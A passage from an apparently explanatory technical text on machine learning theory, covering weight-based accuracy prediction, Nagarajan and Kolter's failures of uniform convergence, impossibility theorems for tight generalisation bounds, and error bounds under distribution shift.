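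The weighted exponent combines the two, and it removed the paradox for the SVHN networks, which supports Martin and Mahoney's explanation of its success on published networks. But it was almost useless within groups of CIFAR10 networks, with an average R² of 0.09, and in one group it ranked most pairs in the wrong order (τ = −0.70). Martin and Mahoney suspect that many of the CIFAR10 networks were overtrained. In several groups, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy.

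### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of the favourable evidence so far comes from the people who developed the method. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing the spectral measures with its own free-energy measure on image classifiers. On the old weights that Martin and colleagues used, the free-energy measure had the opposite correlation with quality across groups of networks. On the newest torchvision weights as of May 2026, it correlated strongly with quality, but the spectral measures "do not predict model quality across model classes". The plain exponent was a poor predictor on both sets.

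Since the paper proposes a rival measure, its comparison may not be neutral. But its own measure's relationship with accuracy also changed direction between the two sets of weights, which suggests that the problem is more general. A relationship found on older versions of an architecture may not hold when developers release better-trained ones. Martin and colleagues had themselves advised caution when comparing very different architectures.

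*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses WeightWatcher to study networks that begin to generalise well only long after fitting their training data, then lose that ability as training continues. The paper finds that the exponent α is informative about the phases of learning, but that layers with α near or below 2 can belong to networks that generalise poorly. Some very well-trained networks also have layers with α far above 2, and researchers don't yet fully understand why.

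The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers tracked the exponent α across checkpoints of an 11-billion-weight language model and used it to help adjust training and select models. This shows that the measure is convenient, but not that it picked out the best checkpoints.

### Learning the relationship from thousands of networks

One can train a regressor, a model that predicts a number, to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights instead of deriving a measure from theory. For this purpose, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks with the same 4,970-weight architecture. The networks classified greyscale images from MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 or SVHN, with about 30,000 networks per data set, and each had its own randomly chosen training settings.

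The best regressor, an ensemble of decision trees, used only 56 numbers per network. For each of the four layers, Unterthiner and colleagues took the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and quartiles of the weights, and did the same for the biases (constants that each unit adds to its input). For each data set, they fitted the ensemble to half of the networks and tested it on the rest, where R² was between 0.984 and 0.993.

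Part of this success probably comes from the easy task of identifying networks that had failed to learn anything. Many of the networks performed at chance level, and a regressor that detects them can get a high R² without distinguishing well between good networks. Among CIFAR10 networks trained with two of the optimisers, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 for every failed network and above 0.1 for all the others. Predictions from the training settings alone, without any weights, already had an R² of 0.92 to 0.94.

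Unterthiner and colleagues also tested each regressor on networks trained on the other three data sets. τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, so the regressors ordered 80 to 90% of pairs correctly, but the accuracies they predicted were often wrong. Most MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while the best CIFAR10 network reached only 56%, and the data used to fit a regressor to one collection contained no information about the range of accuracies in the other.

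Test accuracy was harder to predict for larger networks. A regressor fitted to the small CIFAR10 networks, using only statistics of the last layer, ranked 216 ResNets of three widths. The τ between its predictions and test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths. Ranking the same networks by training accuracy gave 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64, so anyone with the training data could rank them better without the regressor. The small networks hardly overfitted, so the regressor could have learned to predict training accuracy instead of test accuracy. Its predictions did match the ResNets' training accuracy slightly better than their test accuracy.

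Unterthiner and colleagues expect that testing on some held-out examples would be a very strong competitor to their method. They mainly wanted to see what they could learn about training from the weights.

### Fixed weights have no single accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues formally define the problem for one fixed data distribution. Each setting of the weights then has exactly one true accuracy, so accuracy is a function of the weights that the regressor can learn. Accuracy on a different distribution is a different function of the same weights.

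The cat-and-dog network that relies on the corner pixel is 97% accurate on red-pixel photographs and 3% accurate on yellow-pixel ones, so any single accuracy predicted from its weights is wrong by at least 47 percentage points on one of the two sets. Training the predictor on more networks or developing a better theory of eigenvalues would not help, because the weights don't contain information about which photographs the network will be tested on.

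The weights don't determine what the outputs mean. If the developer's training labels used the first output for cats and a user takes it to mean dogs, 97% accuracy becomes 3%. Weight-based predictions work in the experiments because every network was tested on the same kind of images it was trained on, labelled in the same way.

This also applies to the transfer results. A regressor fitted to MNIST networks ranked SVHN networks, which had already been trained on house numbers. It did not predict how well an MNIST network would recognise house numbers. Good transfer therefore suggests that successful training leaves similar patterns in the weights on different tasks, but it gives no evidence about how a network performs on data unlike its own training data.

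To calibrate a method that predicts accuracy on night-vision photographs from a network's weights, a developer could collect many networks with known accuracies on such photographs, but measuring those accuracies takes labelled photographs that could test the new network directly. If the night-vision camera does not exist yet, the developer has to assume that the relationship between weights and accuracy is the same as for older cameras. Methods that combine the weights with a formal description of the new inputs and their correct answers avoid this problem, because the weights and the description together determine the accuracy.

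## Proofs that some bounds cannot be tight

The norm-based bound for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 came to 3.8 × 10²¹%. A better proof might reduce such a bound, but perhaps no proof can reduce it enough to be useful. Theorists have found learning problems where an entire method of proof gives useless bounds for a highly accurate classifier. They have also shown that no single formula can give a tight bound for every algorithm and distribution.

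### Norm-based bounds that rise as the test error falls

Networks usually make fewer mistakes when trained on more data, so a bound that explains a network's accuracy should fall as the training set grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked whether two bounds that contain the product of spectral norms do so, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro.

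They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images. Each update used a single image. Training stopped once 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10, so the bounds could use a margin threshold of 10 for every network. The last column of the table is calculated from the measured rates.

| Quantity | Rate of change with n training images | From 128 to 32,768 images |
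|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls by a factor of 11 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of 9 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | rises by a factor of 256 |
| The two bounds | at least n^0.68 | rise by a factor of 43 |

The bounds divide by √n, but the norms grow so fast with n that the bounds still increase. Older bounds based on the number of weights are also vacuous for such networks, but they shrink with more data.

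Nagarajan and Kolter found that a larger margin threshold did not remove the growth. Measuring distances from the centre of the region where training ends up, instead of from the starting weights, would not help either, because the distance between networks trained on two different samples also grew with sample size. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth depends partly on the training settings.

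### A classifier that fails on its own mirrored training set

Both bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they have to hold for every model in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether uniform convergence itself is the problem by constructing an example simple enough to solve by hand.

In each input, a few numbers carry a signal that depends only on the class, and the other D numbers are Gaussian noise with variance 32/D. The classifier computes a weighted sum of all these numbers and predicts the class from its sign. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step, which adds the training inputs in the positive class to the weights and subtracts those in the negative class.

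The signals reinforce each other in this sum. The noise weights are the sum of unrelated noise vectors, one from each training example. The scores below are for 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. A positive total means a correct answer.

| Input | Signal | The example's own noise | Other examples' noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | about ±1 | about 36 |
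| New example | 4 | 0 | about ±1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | about −28 |

The noise weights are a sum that includes each training example's noise vector, and the dot product of that vector with itself is about 32. A new example has no matching term in the sum, so its noise can change the classifier's answer only if it deviates by about four standard deviations, which makes the true error about 0.004%. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

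This second data set is artificial, but it has the same probability distribution as the first, because reversing Gaussian noise gives equally likely Gaussian noise. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a fraction δ of possible data sets, but on the rest it must limit the difference between measured and true error for every classifier in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that training produces from those remaining data sets.

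If δ = 0.05, the original data set is ignored in at most 5% of draws and the reversed one in at most 5%, so both are kept in at least 90%. For each of these draws, the classifier trained on the original data belongs to the class, and the bound must hold for it on the reversed data. Its measured error there is 100% and its true error is 0.004%, so the bound on the difference must be at least 99.996%.

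Ignoring a different bad data set for each classifier would avoid the problem, but the definition allows only one collection of ignored data sets for the whole class. Bounds that give each classifier its own value fail for much the same reason.

The example also reproduces the growing norms. The weight vector's length grows like √n because training keeps adding noise vectors to it. The standard bound for linear classifiers divides this length by √n, so the bound doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

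### Two spheres and a wide network

In the next example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 points. The inputs have no separate noise dimensions and lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. The test error fell roughly like 1/√n.

They then moved every training point straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. Since the points are uniformly distributed over each sphere, the new data set again has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even with 60,000 points.

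Plots of the network's decision boundary suggest why. The boundary usually runs between the spheres, but it bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. That point is 0.1 away, while two random points on the smaller sphere are about 1.4 apart. A new test point is therefore very unlikely to fall inside a bulge.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a simple overall boundary with many tiny irregularities, which hardly affect the test error but make uniform convergence fail. The spheres experiment supports this conjecture for one artificial task, but it shows the failure by measuring a trained network, without a complete proof like the one for the linear example. The results also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

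Neither example contradicts the classical theorem that a class of classifiers is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution. Learnability is stricter, since it requires success on every distribution.

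### Would a one-sided bound escape?

In both examples, the measured error on the altered data is far above the true error. A developer worries about the opposite case, in which the training error is below the true error. A one-sided bound would limit only how far the true error can exceed the training error, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not cover such bounds.

A one-sided bound exists for the linear example. Every classifier in the reduced class has a tiny true error, so the true error can't exceed the training error by much. But this argument uses the true errors to define the class, so it explains nothing. A useful one-sided bound would need a proof that doesn't rely on already knowing the true errors, and Nagarajan and Kolter think existing techniques are hard to adapt for this.

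PAC-Bayesian bounds usually appear in a one-sided form. An appendix to their paper argues that published bounds of this type can still be no smaller than the two-sided quantity. The kl form of the PAC-Bayesian theorem shows how this can happen, because it limits differences in both directions. Take a posterior Q tightly concentrated around the linear classifier. On the reversed data the training error is 1 and the true error is ε, so the theorem requires

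( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n ≥ kl(1‖ε) = ln(1/ε)

The left-hand side is the same for the original data, since it depends only on Q, the prior, n and δ. The training error on that data is 0, so the upper limit on the true error is the p for which −ln(1 − p) equals the left-hand side. This p is at least 1 − ε, or 99.996%.

The calculation assumes that the posterior also fails on the reversed data, but a posterior that has lost the memorised noise would not fail there. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that this may be why compressing networks or adding noise to them has given good bounds, although they have not tested it.

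### Uniform convergence for a nearby classifier

If we set the noise weights in the linear example to zero, the classifier remains accurate and has so few weights that ordinary bounds work well. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that uniform convergence can't extend such a bound to the original classifier. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that it doesn't have to do the whole job. They introduce a surrogate Q and split the average generalisation gap of the original classifier h into three parts:

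r(h) − r̂(h) = [ r(h) − r(Q) ] + [ r(Q) − r̂(Q) ] + [ r̂(Q) − r̂(h) ]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, which is the surrogate's own gap. Other arguments can bound the differences between the surrogate and the original.

One of their examples resembles the linear one. Suppose each input is a string of 100 bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The algorithm returns a classifier that is wrong only on inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training examples, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. But on a data set made up of these flipped inputs, it is almost certain to get every input wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

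The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with random bits, drawn anew for each prediction. These match the bits of a given opposite with probability 2^(−k), so the surrogate rarely makes the original's mistakes on the opposites. Its average true error equals the original's, so the first part of the split is zero. With k = 20, the theorem limits the original classifier's average gap to about 1.4%.

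The choice of k determines how much the surrogate retains about the training data. If it retains everything, it is the original classifier and uniform convergence fails again. If it retains nothing, its gap is zero on average, but the third part is then the original gap and the equation gives no new information.

Their other example is linear regression with more input features than training examples. The original predictor has the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, and the surrogate is the same predictor trained on labels without noise. Negrea and colleagues later corrected an error in their theorem for this example, which now requires the same condition on the inputs as an earlier analysis by Peter Bartlett and coauthors. The example shows how uniform convergence can contribute to a proof, but the resulting bound is essentially the same as the earlier one.

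In both examples, knowing the distribution makes it possible to choose a good surrogate. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows which details of the training set to forget. The surrogate certificates for image classifiers avoid this problem by measuring the disagreement between the two networks on unlabelled images, but they are looser.

### Do existing bounds already explain the puzzle?

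Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that theorists never needed a new theory of generalisation. In his view, the random-label experiment is evidence only against bounds that penalise a whole class of models, such as those based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity. PAC-Bayesian and Occam bounds allow a class of any size if the developer prefers simple models within it.

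Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a larger penalty on the coefficients of higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can still bend enough to fit pure noise exactly. It therefore behaves like the networks in the random-label experiment, although nobody finds it mysterious. Wilson also cites a guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the error of a CIFAR10 network with millions of weights is at most 16.6%.

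This answers the random-label experiment well, but it does not remove the difficulty in the linear example. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so the Occam penalty must also cover the classifier's 100% error on the reversed data. The penalty must then be close to 100 percentage points, which means the classifier's description takes nearly 3 bits per training example under any code chosen in advance. Compressing the exact classifier therefore cannot produce a useful Occam bound.

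The evidence from real networks still favours Wilson on one point. The certificates for compressed networks prove that uniform convergence does not always fail, although Nagarajan and Kolter prove that it can. But most of these certificates apply to networks that researchers restricted or modified, so they don't show whether an ordinary trained network contains the irregularities that cause the failure.

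### No formula is tight for every algorithm and distribution

The results so far concern one method of proof. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider every bound that uses only the training set and the trained model, however it is proved. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions. The study by Jiang and colleagues, in which none of the bounds was uniformly tight, prompted this work.

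The theorem applies to the overparameterised setting, defined as one where the training set is too small for any algorithm to do well on all the distributions under consideration. For a class with VC dimension d and n training examples, where n is at most d/2, every formula misses the true error by about (d − n)/(4d) or more at least around half the time, in one of two situations. That is a miss of at least about 12.5 percentage points.

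A collection of 100,000 photographs, each labelled by a coin toss, illustrates the proof. Each photograph is equally likely to be drawn, and the training set has 50,000 examples.

- In one situation, the algorithm always returns a certain labelling of the collection, which happens to be the correct one. Its true error is zero.
- In the other, the algorithm picks at random among all labellings that fit the training set. It is wrong on about half of the photographs it hasn't seen, so its true error is about 25% or more.

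In both situations the formula receives a training set and a random labelling that fits it. Each such pair has exactly the same probability in both situations, so the pair cannot be used to determine which situation produced it. A formula that returns 12.5% is off by at least about 12.5 points in both, and any value closer to the correct one in one situation is further from it in the other.

The inputs can be ordinary photographs, but, unusually, the labels may have any relationship to them. A bound that is valid for every distribution must also hold when coin tosses determine the labels, even though real labels do not arise this way.

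Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC and Rademacher bounds, norm-based bounds, sharpness measures and some compression bounds. They acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds meet the definitions, or about whether uniform tightness is important. The theorem does not apply to validation sets, because they provide examples that are not in the training set.

### Knowing the algorithm helps only up to a point

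A formula that also took the algorithm as input could distinguish the two situations. For an algorithm that always returns the same labelling, the training error is a good estimate of the true error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for formulas that take a complete description of the algorithm as input. In the overparameterised setting, if an algorithm learns certain subsets of a rich class well, no such formula can estimate its true error accurately on all distributions.

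Parity functions illustrate the trade-off. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

Suppose the inputs have three bits and the training set contains 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. Two parity functions fit. One returns the first bit, and the other returns 1 if exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. An algorithm that prefers functions without the third bit returns the first function. Its true error is 0% if that function is correct and 50% if the other one is. The training set, the algorithm and the trained model are identical in the two cases, so even a formula that uses all three has to guess. (The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the difficulty does not depend on distribution shift.)

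For algorithms with this kind of preference and fewer training examples than input bits, every formula is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least 14%. The paper extends parities to classification with more than two labels. With 11 labels, the error is either 0 or about 91%, and every formula is off by at least 45 points more than 40% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss between the two possible errors.

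An algorithm with fewer preferred functions is easier to assess. The algorithms in the theorem have 2ⁿ preferred functions for n training examples, so a wrong function may well fit the data by chance. If an algorithm had only 2^(n−20) preferred functions, the chance that a wrong one fits all n examples would be at most about one in a million. A perfect fit would then be convincing evidence of a low true error, but the algorithm would succeed on far fewer parity functions.

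Learning parities is very different from classifying photographs. But neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks provably learn a suitable subset of them by gradient descent, so the result does apply to some networks.

### Which algorithms have tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, replace "all distributions" with an average over a fixed family of distributions. One of their theorems covers any class with a large VC dimension d and training sets of at most √d/10 examples. For each such class, there is a set of functions and a family of distributions such that, for every algorithm that prefers those functions, any estimate of its true error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability at least one in six.

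This condition is restrictive. The network with three hidden layers of 512 units has a VC dimension of at most about 116 million, so √d/10 is at most about 1,100, and the theorem does not apply to training that network on 50,000 images. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for training sets that are larger but still much smaller than d.

The paper also shows that a tight bound does exist for an algorithm and a family of distributions if removing several training examples hardly changes the algorithm's loss. Gastpar and colleagues relate the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss given the training set. In the three-bit example, the true error can still be 0% or 50% after we have seen the training set, so this variance is large and any estimate of the error is unreliable.

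Nagarajan and Kolter recommend exploring stability as an alternative to uniform convergence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that stability can give bounds in settings without uniform convergence. The linear example is such a setting. Removing one training example changes the score of a new example by only about 0.03, compared with a signal of 4, so the true error hardly changes.

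Whether the algorithm is stable depends on the definition. Uniform stability is measured on the worst possible test example, which in the linear example is the removed example with its noise reversed. The classifier gets it wrong before the removal and almost certainly right afterwards, so the algorithm is not uniformly stable. It is stable only on average over new examples.

Turning stability into a certificate for a real network is difficult. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a bound on the generalisation gap that vanishes as n grows, provided the stability term falls like a power of n, but this condition has to be proved for the network in question. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that calculating uniform stability directly requires searching over neighbouring training sets and all test examples,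 which is usually intractable for deep networks.

### Why tight certificates are still possible

Gastpar and colleagues conclude from their 2023 theorems that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should either name the distributions on which it is tight or state an assumption about the algorithm that rules out the trade-off. Without such an assumption, the bound can still be valid everywhere, but it will be loose for some combinations of algorithm and distribution.

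The theorems only rule out bounds that are tight in all cases, so a certificate can still be tight for one network on one task. For the 100,000 randomly labelled photographs, almost every labelling takes about 100,000 bits to describe, so with 50,000 training examples and no training errors, the Occam bound limits the true error to about 83%. This limit is valid for both algorithms in the proof, but it is very loose for the one that has the correct labels. If the labels followed a rule with a 1,000-bit description, the same formula would give 8.4% for a model that used this rule.

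The developer doesn't have to know in advance which case applies, because a low certificate must be tight, as the true error lies between zero and the certificate. A high certificate could mean either that the network is bad or that the formula is loose for it.

The tightest certificates for image classifiers also rely on the algorithm having learned the prior without any influence from the examples used to compute the bound. This cannot be checked from the final network and the full training set alone, because it depends on how the developer used the data.

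## What theory can say when the test distribution differs

Almost every bound so far assumes that the training examples come from the test distribution. In the PAC-Bayesian proof, for instance, a probability cancels only because the training and test errors are defined on the same distribution. If the distributions differ, the training data alone can't bound the test error, so the developer also has to assume something about how the two distributions are related.

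### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose again that the training photographs have a red pixel in the corner, and that all the photographs from a new camera have a yellow one. In one possible world, the trained network's label is correct for every yellow-pixel photograph. In another, the opposite label is always correct. Red-pixel photographs have the same labels in both worlds, so the developer gets the same training data and the same network. The network's error on the new camera's photographs is 0% in the first world and 100% in the second.

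Any formula that uses only the weights and the training data, such as a norm, sharpness or the marginal likelihood, gives the same number in both worlds. As an estimate, that number is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. An upper limit that holds with 95% probability in the second world has to be 100% at least 95% of the time, and so it is just as high in the first. Unlabelled photographs from the new camera don't help, because only their labels differ between the worlds.

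We know the second world is absurd for cats and dogs from our experience of animals and cameras, not from the network. More plausible pairs of worlds cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If two plausible ways of labelling the new photographs differ on 20% of them, and the network follows one of the two on those photographs, its error rates in the two worlds differ by 20 percentage points. Any single estimate of its error rate is then off by at least 10 points in one of the worlds.

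Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove results of this type in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Their learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They consider three common assumptions:

- **Covariate shift.** The inputs may change, but any given input has the same label, or the same label probabilities, in both distributions.
- **Similar inputs.** The models under consideration can barely tell the two sets of inputs apart.
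- **A good joint model.** Some model in a small, known class has a low error on both distributions.

No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions. The pixel example shows why adding a good joint model isn't enough. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since no photograph has both a red and a yellow corner pixel. A class of just two networks, the ordinary one and one that swaps its answers when the pixel is yellow, contains a good joint model for either world, but the data give no way to determine which network that is.

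In the paper's example with similar inputs, source and target points alternate at equal distances along a line. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. Each model is a threshold that assigns label 1 below it and label 0 above it. With 1,000 points of each kind, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Covariate shift holds again, because no point belongs to both distributions. Yet a threshold that labels every source point correctly mislabels at least 999 of the 1,000 target points.

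Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it doesn't constrain the labels of inputs that the source never produces, and hardly any two photographs are identical. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add very strong assumptions about how the distributions relate and still find that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are easier to obtain than labelled ones.

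### What an assumption about the shift buys

Suppose a certificate bounds the network's error on the source distribution S at 3%. Bounding the difference between S and the target distribution T then also bounds the error on T. There are several ways to measure this difference.

**Density ratio.** Assume that no labelled photograph is more than five times as likely under T as under S. Adding up the probabilities of all the photographs that the network gets wrong gives

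target error = Σ T(x, y) ≤ 5 · Σ S(x, y) = 5 · source error ≤ 15%

The error can reach this limit. For example, if photographs taken at dusk make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, and all the network's mistakes are on those photographs, its error rises from 3% to exactly 15%.

The **total variation distance** between S and T is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Mislabelling a photograph is one such event, so if the network's error rate is at most 3% under S and the distance is 0.2, its error rate under T is at most 23%.

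**KL divergence.** The change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayesian proof also works for distributions over photographs. Let φ be a positive number c when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

c · target error ≤ KL(T‖S) + ln( 1 + source error · (e^c − 1) )

With a divergence of 0.1 nats and c = 1.6, the right-hand side is 0.212, and dividing by 1.6 gives a limit of about 13%. The order of the two distributions matters. If KL(S‖T) is 0.1 nats instead, the limit is about 17%.

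| Assumption | Limit for a 1% source certificate | Limit for a 3% source certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Total variation distance 0.2 | 21% | 23% |
| KL(T‖S) of 0.1 nats | 8% | 13% |

A better source certificate helps most under the density-ratio assumption. Under total variation, 20 points remain however good the network is on the source.

None of these limits is useful in the yellow-pixel example. No photograph with the yellow pixel could have come from the source, so the density ratio and the KL divergence are infinite and the total variation distance is 1. The same is true of any visible mark that appears on every new photograph but no source photograph, even if the mark is unrelated to cats and dogs.

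The developer also can't simply measure these distances. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that, without further assumptions, finite samples don't give accurate estimates of total variation or KL divergence. A value such as 0.2 therefore has to come from knowledge of how the shift arises, for example that only the share of dusk photographs will change. Ben-David and colleagues' bound adds twice the total variation distance, which would give 43% here. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that adds it only once.

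If covariate shift holds and the developer knows the density ratio for each photograph, the limit can be much tighter. The developer weights each mistake on a held-out source photograph by that photograph's ratio, then divides the total by the number of held-out photographs. The expected value of this weighted error is exactly the target error. If the ratios go up to 5, Hoeffding's margin is five times as wide as usual, or 6.1 percentage points for 10,000 photographs. A weighted error of 4% would then put the target error at about 10% at most.

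In practice, the developer would have to estimate the ratios from unlabelled inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues examine a method that chooses weights to make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. They construct two tasks that the learner cannot distinguish, and show that this reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

### The adaptation bound

Total variation distance counts every difference between the two distributions, including those that don't affect the network. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replace it with a distance that depends on the class of models. For every model h in the class,

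target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

- **The source error** is the quantity that an ordinary certificate limits.
- **The divergence D** compares how often two models disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. D is the largest difference for any pair of models in the class.
- **The joint error λ** is the smallest sum of source and target errors that a single model in the class achieves.

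To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. As with the surrogate certificates for image classifiers, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on the target. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if h has a source error of 3%, D is 10 points, and h* has an error of 2% on each distribution, the target error of h is at most 17%.

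In the two worlds, the sizes of D and λ depend on which models the class contains. Suppose the photographs from the two cameras differ only in the corner pixel, and no model in the class responds to it. Then D is zero, and λ is small in the first world but close to 100% in the second. If the class also contains the network that swaps its answers, λ is small in both worlds, but D is 100 points. This is because that network and the ordinary one agree on all red-pixel photographs and disagree on all yellow-pixel ones.

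The developer can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs. If the best possible classifier of the right type is correct 55% of the time on equal numbers of each, D is 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10 points. But finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most useful types. A poorly trained one makes D look too small, and the result is then no longer an upper limit.

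For neural networks, the measured D is 100 points. Because they can fit random labels, some pair of networks will agree on every source photograph in the sample and disagree on every target photograph. Even small classes need a lot of data. For a VC dimension of 10, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 57 points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and about 7 points with a million.

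The joint error λ depends on the target labels, so unlabelled inputs are not enough to estimate it. Users of the bound usually assume λ is small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that neither D nor λ can be dropped without a further assumption.

The source error is a different matter. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces the source error and D with a single quantity:

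M(h) = max over f in the class of [ how often h and f disagree on the target − source error of f ]

The target error of h is then at most M(h) + λ. If f is the best joint model, the share of target examples on which h and f disagree is at most M(h) plus the source error of f. Adding the target error of f gives the bound. Suppose there is no shift and the best model in the class has an error of 10%, so that λ is 20%. The older bound for this model is 30%. Standard algorithms can find a predictor with M close to zero, for which M(h) + λ is about 20%.

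Computing M takes labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, so it can't be computed without target data, and λ is still unknown. Stavropoulos's work belongs to a line of research in which the algorithm may return no model if it detects a shift. This approach is a sensible response to the impossibility theorems, but it also requires target inputs.

### PAC-Bayesian versions

D is hard to compute because it depends on the worst pair of models. Pascal Germain and coauthors avoided this in 2013 by averaging over pairs of models drawn from the posterior Q. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, give the bound for two classes as

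r_T(Q) ≤ r_S(Q) + | d_S(Q) − d_T(Q) | + λ(Q)

Here r_S and r_T are the average source and target errors, and d_S and d_T are the rates at which two random models from Q disagree on each distribution. The developer can estimate both disagreement rates by drawing networks from Q and running them on unlabelled photographs. The last term is the sum of the target error of the best possible posterior and the rates at which its models disagree with those from Q on the source and on the target.

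Since λ(Q) depends on Q, training that reduces the first two terms might increase the third without anyone noticing. Germain and colleagues call this a major weakness and propose a second bound, which was presented in 2016. It starts from an identity. With two classes, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

r(Q) = ½ d(Q) + e(Q)

where e(Q) is the probability that two random models from Q are both wrong. On the target, the developer can measure d without labels, so only e has to carry over from the source. If the density ratio is at most β wherever the source has any probability, then

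r_T(Q) ≤ ½ d_T(Q) + β · e_S(Q) + η

The term η covers target examples that the source could never produce. It is at most the probability of such examples. (The general theorem also allows various averages of the density ratio in place of its maximum.)

Suppose two random models disagree on 2% of source photographs and are both wrong on another 2%, so that r_S is 3%. If they disagree on 6% of the target photographs and β is 5, the limit is 6%/2 + 5 × 2% = 13%. The plain density-ratio argument gives 15%, because it uses the largest possible target disagreement, 10%, instead of the measured 6%. If all the models make the same mistakes on the target photographs, d_T stays low and the limit depends on β and η being right.

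When the two distributions are the same, the adaptation bound still adds λ, but this bound equals the true error. Its terms are defined on the full distributions, so a certificate computed from samples must also include the usual PAC-Bayesian penalties for estimating them. For linear classifiers, *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives explicit formulas for the disagreement and the joint error.

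*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) extends a later version of the 2013 bound to data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. The mismatch term uses target inputs that arrive before each forecast. The remaining term is the change in e between source and target, which again nobody can estimate without target labels. The paper's forecasting experiments use the bound to guide training, but they replace the exact disagreement with a substitute, so the result is not a strict certificate.

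| Term | Where it appears | What is needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | Adaptation bound, 2013 bound | Labelled source examples |
| Joint error e_S | 2016 bound | Labelled source examples |
| KL(Q‖P) | PAC-Bayesian penalties | The prior and the posterior |
| Divergence D | Adaptation bound | Unlabelled inputs from both distributions |
| Disagreement d_T | 2013 and 2016 bounds | Unlabelled target inputs |
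| M(h) | Multiaccuracy bound | Labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs |
| Density ratio β | 2016 bound | Unlabelled target inputs under covariate shift, otherwise target labels |
| λ and λ(Q) | Adaptation, multiaccuracy and 2013 bounds | Target labels |
| η | 2016 bound | Unknown, but at most the probability of target examples that the source never produces |

Without target data, the developer can compute only the first three rows and has to assume values for the others. A developer with target labels could measure λ but would not need it, because they could use the held-out bound instead.

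### Distances between distributions that do not overlap

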